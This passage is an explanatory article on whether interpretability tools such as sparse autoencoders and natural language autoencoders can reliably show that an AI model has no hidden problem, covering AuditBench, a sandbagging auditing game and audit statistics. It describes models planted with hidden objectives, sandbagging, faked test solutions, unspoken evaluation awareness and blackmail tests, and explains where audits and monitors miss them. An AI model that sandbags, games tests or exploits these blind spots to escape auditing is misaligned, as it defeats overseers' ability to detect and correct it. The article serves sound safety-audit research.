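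SAEs gave "little benefit" on any type of target. They ranked behind the three batch tools and behind two tools that do use activations, a steering method and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). How the target had learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

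The SAE did help with one model, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation but showed this scepticism only when discussing specific legislation. Agents identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it. The SAE tool showed them latents for AI governance and regulation, which led them to ask about AI policy. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it may not be typical. Agents did better on the same model with activation oracles (14 successes) and with two of the batch tools (15 each).

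The ground truth in such a benchmark can also be incomplete, because it covers only the behaviour that researchers planted, and the model may have other flaws they don't know about. A scan of 11,060 investigations found that about a fifth contained an unplanned behaviour, in which the target model wrote the user's next message as well as its own. An agent that reported this flaw would have received no credit for it. Sheshadri and colleagues later corrected the error in the training data that had caused the behaviour, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

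### Why evidence may not help the investigator

Some AuditBench tools produced useful evidence when tested on their own but didn't raise the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents may not use a tool they are given. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for making the target continue raw text, the agent never called it. A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that could read summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could not. In half of the runs where agents read the summaries, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that other agents almost never raised.

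The third explanation matters most for SAEs. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The SAE tool returned a latent labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The connection is obvious to someone who knows about the behaviour, but agents who didn't know asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked whether the target was faking its solutions. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence, so a test in which the judge knows the answer will make an SAE look more useful than it is in an audit.

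### SAEs in the sandbagging game

The same problem makes it hard to interpret the SAE results in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding a capability during an evaluation, for example so that a dangerous model seems harmless. The red team made five models. Two did worse than they could on certain evaluations, and the other three were benign but had oddities meant to cause false alarms. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging, and on what.

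After 160 hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbagging models and labelled all three benign models as sandbagging. In a second phase, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

The blue team hadn't used SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, with the answers known, Taylor and colleagues applied Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to the two sandbagging models, both fine-tuned from that model. The most active latents included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. In the original Llama, more of the top latents were about the task, such as step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

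In one of the sandbagging models, a latent labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active on evaluations than on ordinary requests, and the difference was larger than in the original Llama. This might have made the blue team suspicious, but the latent wasn't among the most active ones, so they would probably not have looked at it. It also tracked the amount of sandbagging only weakly, and the blue team didn't have the original model for comparison.

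The original Llama could also have caused a false alarm. Its most active latent on the evaluations was one for explaining why the model can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. This latent wasn't among the 20 most active on ordinary requests. An auditor who saw this latent active in an unknown model could easily have taken it as a sign of sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped. Their analysis covered none of the three benign models, so it can't show how often using the SAE would have led to false alarms, which were the blue team's main problem.

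The sandbagging models may also have had no internal concept of sandbagging. The red team trained the behaviour directly, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent themselves as deliberately underperforming. If so, even a complete SAE would have no latent for sandbagging, although it might still have latents for whatever triggers the behaviour.

Auditors have done better when the target wasn't trained to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that were openly trying to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two benign ones.

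### Four reasons for a miss

An SAE audit can miss a planted behaviour for four reasons, each with a different remedy.

An SAE may have no latent for a concept involved in the hidden behaviour. Concepts that are rare in an SAE's training text often don't get a latent, as with the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. An invented Oxford study, for example, never appears in generic text, so an SAE trained on such text wouldn't have a latent specifically for that study at any practical width. Adding relevant text to the training data would help, but the auditor would have to know what to add.

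A suitable latent may exist but have a misleading label. People or language models usually write labels from the texts that activate a latent most, and those texts may show only its ordinary use. One example may be the refusal latent that was active while Llama answered evaluation questions. Labels based on the audited model's own conversations might be more accurate.

The SAE may have been trained on a different model or different data. AuditBench and the sandbagging analysis both applied an SAE trained on the original Llama to fine-tuned versions of it. Such an SAE can still detect a behaviour that relies on concepts the original model already had, such as AI regulation. If fine-tuning created a new direction, the old dictionary would have nothing that matches it, and much of that direction would end up in the reconstruction error. This can cause a missing latent, but the remedy is to retrain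 the SAE on the audited model rather than widen it.

Finally, the auditor may never run the SAE on an input that triggers the behaviour. In AuditBench, the SAE tool used 50 fixed, generic prompts, and the agent couldn't choose its own. Suppose a behaviour appears on one prompt in 1,000. The chance that at least one of 50 random prompts triggers it is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The auditor would need about 3,000 prompts to raise this to 95%. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that use activations helped agents find this behaviour. A batch tool that made the model write users' messages found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, because many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

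The SAE tool's filters could have caused further misses. For each token, the tool took the 50 most active latents, removed those with low-level meanings, and discarded the token if the remaining latents had no common theme. This made the output short enough to read, but it could discard the one relevant latent on a token where the others were unrelated.

Someone who knows the planted behaviour can tell these reasons apart. They can first confirm that the model shows the behaviour on the test inputs, then probe the activations and the latents for the behaviour or its trigger. If only the activation probe works, retraining the SAE on the audited model would show whether the mismatch caused the failure. If a single latent detects the behaviour well but nobody would find it from its description, the label caused the failure. A failure on either of AuditBench's standalone tests could have any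 of the four causes. In one test, a model that doesn't know the behaviour tries to guess it from the tool's output. In the other, a judge who knows the behaviour looks for strong evidence of it in that output.

### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids some of these problems by replacing the SAE's list of latents with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the audited model. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation:

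activation X → text → reconstruction X̂

Training rewards both copies for making the squared length of X − X̂ small. This loss does not require the text to be true or readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on text summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Training on the summaries alone gives an explained variance of 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

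Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on the model with the hidden objective, using agents without access to the training data. The agents found the objective 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's output described this as an instance of known reward-model biases. The 13% result from 2025 isn't comparable because that test used a different investigator.

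The NLA's training text didn't include the Oxford documents either, yet some of its descriptions named the study. An SAE trained on the same layer had no clear latent for reward-model bias, which suggests that it lost information the activations contained. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, whose weights already encoded facts about the study, and the verbaliser may have added facts that weren't in the activation. A correct hint is useful to an auditor wherever it comes from, but a probe would be a safer comparison for measuring the SAE's completeness.

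An NLA has no latents that could be missing or mislabelled, and it can start from the audited model itself. It still needs suitable inputs and a suitable layer. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions that mentioned some of the individual preferences but never reward models. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

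A description can leave things out just as a list of latents can, so the completeness question remains. With an explained variance of 0.6–0.8, a variable could easily be missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words, such as the trigger for a planted behaviour.

They report one clear omission. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The NLA detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

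Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked the descriptions against facts known from the input. On a classification task, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during training. They suggest that the activation may not contain the remaining information, that the information may be hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. A probe on the same activations would help distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

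NLAs can make false claims as well as omit information. They often invented details of the text that the model was reading, and further training didn't reduce this. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text against the text itself, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

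The advantage on the hidden-objective model may not extend to ordinary behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict whether a specific change to a prompt would change what a model did, then ran the changed prompt to check. Agents with an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle predicted no better than agents that had only read the conversation. The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and its proposed cause, but both were already visible in the conversation, and the output almost never indicated that one led to the other. An accurate description of an activation can therefore add nothing to what an auditor already knows. The test provides little evidence about deliberately hidden behaviours, because most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and nobody had trained the models to hide them.

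## What an SAE search that finds nothing is worth in a safety audit

An auditor can use an SAE to find and investigate a suspicious latent, such as one about concealment that is active while the model reports its test results. An auditor can also treat a search that finds nothing as evidence that the model is safe, but only this second use depends on the SAE's completeness.

An auditor can check a suspicious latent by other means, and it is just as useful a lead if the SAE has missed a thousand other features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up leads this way in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Their NLA indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and they checked their findings with independent methods. A search that finds nothing gives the auditor nothing to check, so its value depends on how likely it was to find a problem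 if there was one.

Governments increasingly want evidence that models have no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that recent laws and frameworks presume that someone can verify this. Behavioural tests can't, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to examine models' internals too, but they don't think interpretability is mature enough to provide that verification on its own.

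### How much a silent search lowers the risk

Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a hidden problem at 10% before the search. The search has a catch rate r, the chance that it finds a problem that exists, and it never raises a false alarm. After a silent search, the chance of a problem is

P(problem | silent) = 0.1(1 − r) / (0.1(1 − r) + 0.9)

The table applies this to 1,000 models, of which 100 have a problem.

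| Catch rate | Problems missed | Silent searches | Chance of a problem after a silent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 9.1% |

With a catch rate of 10%, the auditor has learned almost nothing.

The catch rate depends on the test inputs and the auditor as well as on the SAE's completeness. Suppose the prior chance of a problem is 10%. If the problem exists, the test inputs trigger it 80% of the time, the SAE has a usable latent in 60% of those cases, and the auditor recognises what the latent means in half of those. The catch rate is then 24%, and a search that finds nothing leaves a 7.8% chance of a problem. A perfectly complete SAE would raise the catch rate only to 40%, which leaves a 6.3% chance. If the search used 50 random prompts and the behaviour appeared on one prompt in 1,000, even a perfect SAE and a perfect auditor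 would leave a 9.6% chance.

Real searches also raise false alarms, as the original Llama's refusal latent could have done in the sandbagging game. If a search flags half of the models with problems and half of those without, finding nothing leaves the chance of a problem at 10%. Auditors who learn to dismiss false alarms will probably dismiss some real problems too, which lowers the catch rate.

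Most auditors will have questioned the model before they use an SAE. The relevant catch rate is therefore the SAE's rate on problems the questioning missed, which are likely to be harder to find than average.

### From known variables to unknown ones

Nobody can directly measure what share of unknown problems an SAE search would catch. Using the share of known variables that the SAE captures as an estimate will often give too high a figure, because researchers mostly test common concepts and SAEs are worst at rare ones.

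Suppose an SAE captures 95% of common concepts and 10% of rare ones. On a test set of 90 common concepts and 10 rare ones, it captures 86.5%. If 70% of hidden problems depend on rare concepts, it captures the concepts behind only 35.5% of those problems. If the chance of a problem was 10% before the search, and the rest of the search works perfectly but finds nothing, the chance is still 6.7%. Using the test-set score instead would give 1.5%.

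A change in feature frequencies can matter even more. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic test of a training method that assumes a range of feature frequencies. The method recovered all 128 features when the assumed range covered the true frequencies and 3.9% of them when it did not.

Researchers can also use the labels of known variables to pick out the best latent, but an auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such labels and has to notice the right latent among thousands.

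Tests on known variables can also understate the catch rate. If researchers describe a variable in terms the model doesn't use, such as white and black discs in Othello, a perfect latent will score poorly.

A hidden problem may also involve several ordinary concepts, such as deception, rewards and being watched. If the auditor has an independent 40% chance of noticing each of three concepts, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Repetition helps in the same way, since a latent that is active on only 10% of the relevant tokens will be active at least once in 30 tokens about 96% of the time, if the misses are independent. Feature absorption makes the misses less independent, because a latent can miss the same words every time.

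An SAE's coverage of common concepts may accurately predict, or even underestimate, its coverage of a problem made of familiar parts, but it is a poor predictor for something like the invented Oxford study. An auditor who doesn't know what the problem is can't tell which case applies.

### What laboratories do now

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes analyses of the model's activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these analyses, describes an SAE trained on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic's researchers used gradients to find which latents mattered causally. The latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". This kind of analysis can help explain behaviour already observed, but an SAE on one layer gives weak evidence that something is absent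 from the rest of the model.

For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic monitored activations for preset concepts, including reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. If such monitoring detects nothing, that result applies at most to the preset concepts.

By November, Anthropic was scoring whole transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for several internal states. A score of 1 means the state is "absent from the readouts", which is careful wording because a state the tools can't detect would also score 1. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the state to something the model does. For evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36% for Opus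 5.5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic doesn't rest its claims of absence on SAEs alone. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", based on experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of the training the models received, and an alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

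In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey described a broader change at Anthropic. The team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially investigating the causes of bad behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

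Investigating incidents and monitoring conversations require completeness to different degrees. An investigation starts from a known incident, so a partial list of features can still point to the cause. A monitor searches every conversation, and when it flags nothing, the value of that result depends on the share of problems the monitor catches.

The team is still working on SAEs. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a variant called the turn-averaged SAE in *Circuits Updates*. The team is also developing other ways to read activations. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported that their J++ lens, a linear map from activations to concepts, revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses.

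In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on safety problems, with measurable tasks to check its progress. The team thought it had relied too heavily on reconstruction and sparsity in 2024, because nobody knew what a lower but non-zero error implied about an SAE's usefulness. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends building a dataset instead when the target is known. Nanda had already told Wiblin, in a September 2025 interview for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems think.

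Nanda and colleagues' main example is a null result that turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. According to Nanda and colleagues, SAEs did not work better than this simpler steering method.

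### Could better dictionaries close the gap?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a more ambitious goal of looking inside a model to systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. A full inventory of that knowledge would require a complete SAE.

Many causes of misses can be at least partly remedied. Wider dictionaries capture rarer concepts, and better training recovered most of the rare features in SynthSAEBench. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite work in which specialised sampling of the training data helped SAEs capture rare concepts. Even partial progress would help, since raising the catch rate from 50% to 90% cuts the risk that remains after a search finds nothing by about four fifths.

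The auditor still needs evidence that the catch rate has risen, which the usual scores don't provide. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that an SAE could capture only 50% or even 10% of a model's features and still change the model's prediction loss by only a small fraction of a unit. BeFOND's much smaller improvement on Gemma suggests that gains on synthetic data may not carry over to real models. Widening the SAE alone is an inefficient way to capture very rare concepts.

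### Reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers may not need SAEs to untangle a network. Many had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation. Cammarata thinks he and others misread the classic evidence, and he argues that most of these neurons started with one concept and expanded to related ones. One neuron, for example, first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

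In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) had one main function and about 7% had two related ones. Researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older vision model, with modern architectural improvements but the same size and data. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

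If Cammarata is right, examining neurons directly would remove one cause of misses, reconstruction error, because a layer's neuron values determine its output exactly. But an auditor would still depend on the labels and the test inputs, and would also have to examine the attention heads. A label for a neuron's main function could omit the offshoot that matters, and the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands would number 20,000–40,000 in a million.

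In tests on known variables, SAE latents matched chess pieces better than single neurons did, but they had no advantage over neurons on the *MIB* benchmark.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a further objection, which is that the results depend on the text Goodfire used. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens that cause glitches, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also relays a second Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. Like explained variance, that average could hide the loss of a rare variable.

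### Checks to report with a silent search

*Planted controls* come closest to measuring the catch rate. A separate team trains copies of the model to have known problems and mixes them with unaltered copies. The auditor then runs the same search on every copy without knowing which are which. The share of planted problems found estimates the catch rate, and the share of unaltered copies flagged estimates the false alarm rate. If the auditor finds all 20 planted problems, the catch rate for problems of that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Showing a catch rate of at least 99% at the same confidence would take about 300 planted problems with no misses.

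AuditBench shows that such tests are practical and that the controls need to vary, because success depended heavily on how researchers had trained the target model. Planted controls can't rule out a natural problem that is harder to find than any of the planted ones. Nanda and colleagues similarly worry that researchers who use model organisms can end up studying the quirks of an artificial model.

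An auditor can test whether the SAE has dropped a concept they can name by training probes on the SAE's error and measuring how much the error adds to the latents. The fine-tuning documents were easier to detect from the error, which suggests that this check can find real losses. A negative result applies only to labeled concepts and to information that this type of probe can read. It also doesn't show whether the auditor would have noticed the right latent.

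Training several dictionaries with different random seeds can reveal an unstable result, and agreement between seeds was a good sign of correct directions in Choi and colleagues' synthetic data. But a second search that finds nothing adds less evidence if both dictionaries miss the same things. Suppose the chance of a problem is 10% before any search, and the catch rate is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. One search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a problem to 5.3%, the same as if the catch rate were 50%. If a second search has the same unknown catch rate and also finds nothing, the chance falls to 4.4%, whereas two independent searches that each catch half of all problems would lower it to 2.7%. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so 4.4% is probably more realistic. Training the dictionaries on different text might make their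 misses less alike.

*Recall by frequency* gives separate recall figures for common, less common and rare concepts instead of one average. The auditor counts how often each known concept appears in the SAE's training text and reports what share of its occurrences the matching latent detects. The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet and on synthetic data both support this check, because the rarest concepts or features fared worst in each. The check can't show how rare the hidden problem is or how strongly the model represents it. An auditor who expects an unusual problem should use the figure for the rarest group, but that group has the fewest examples, so its recall is uncertain. If a latent detects three of five occurrences, its true recall could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.
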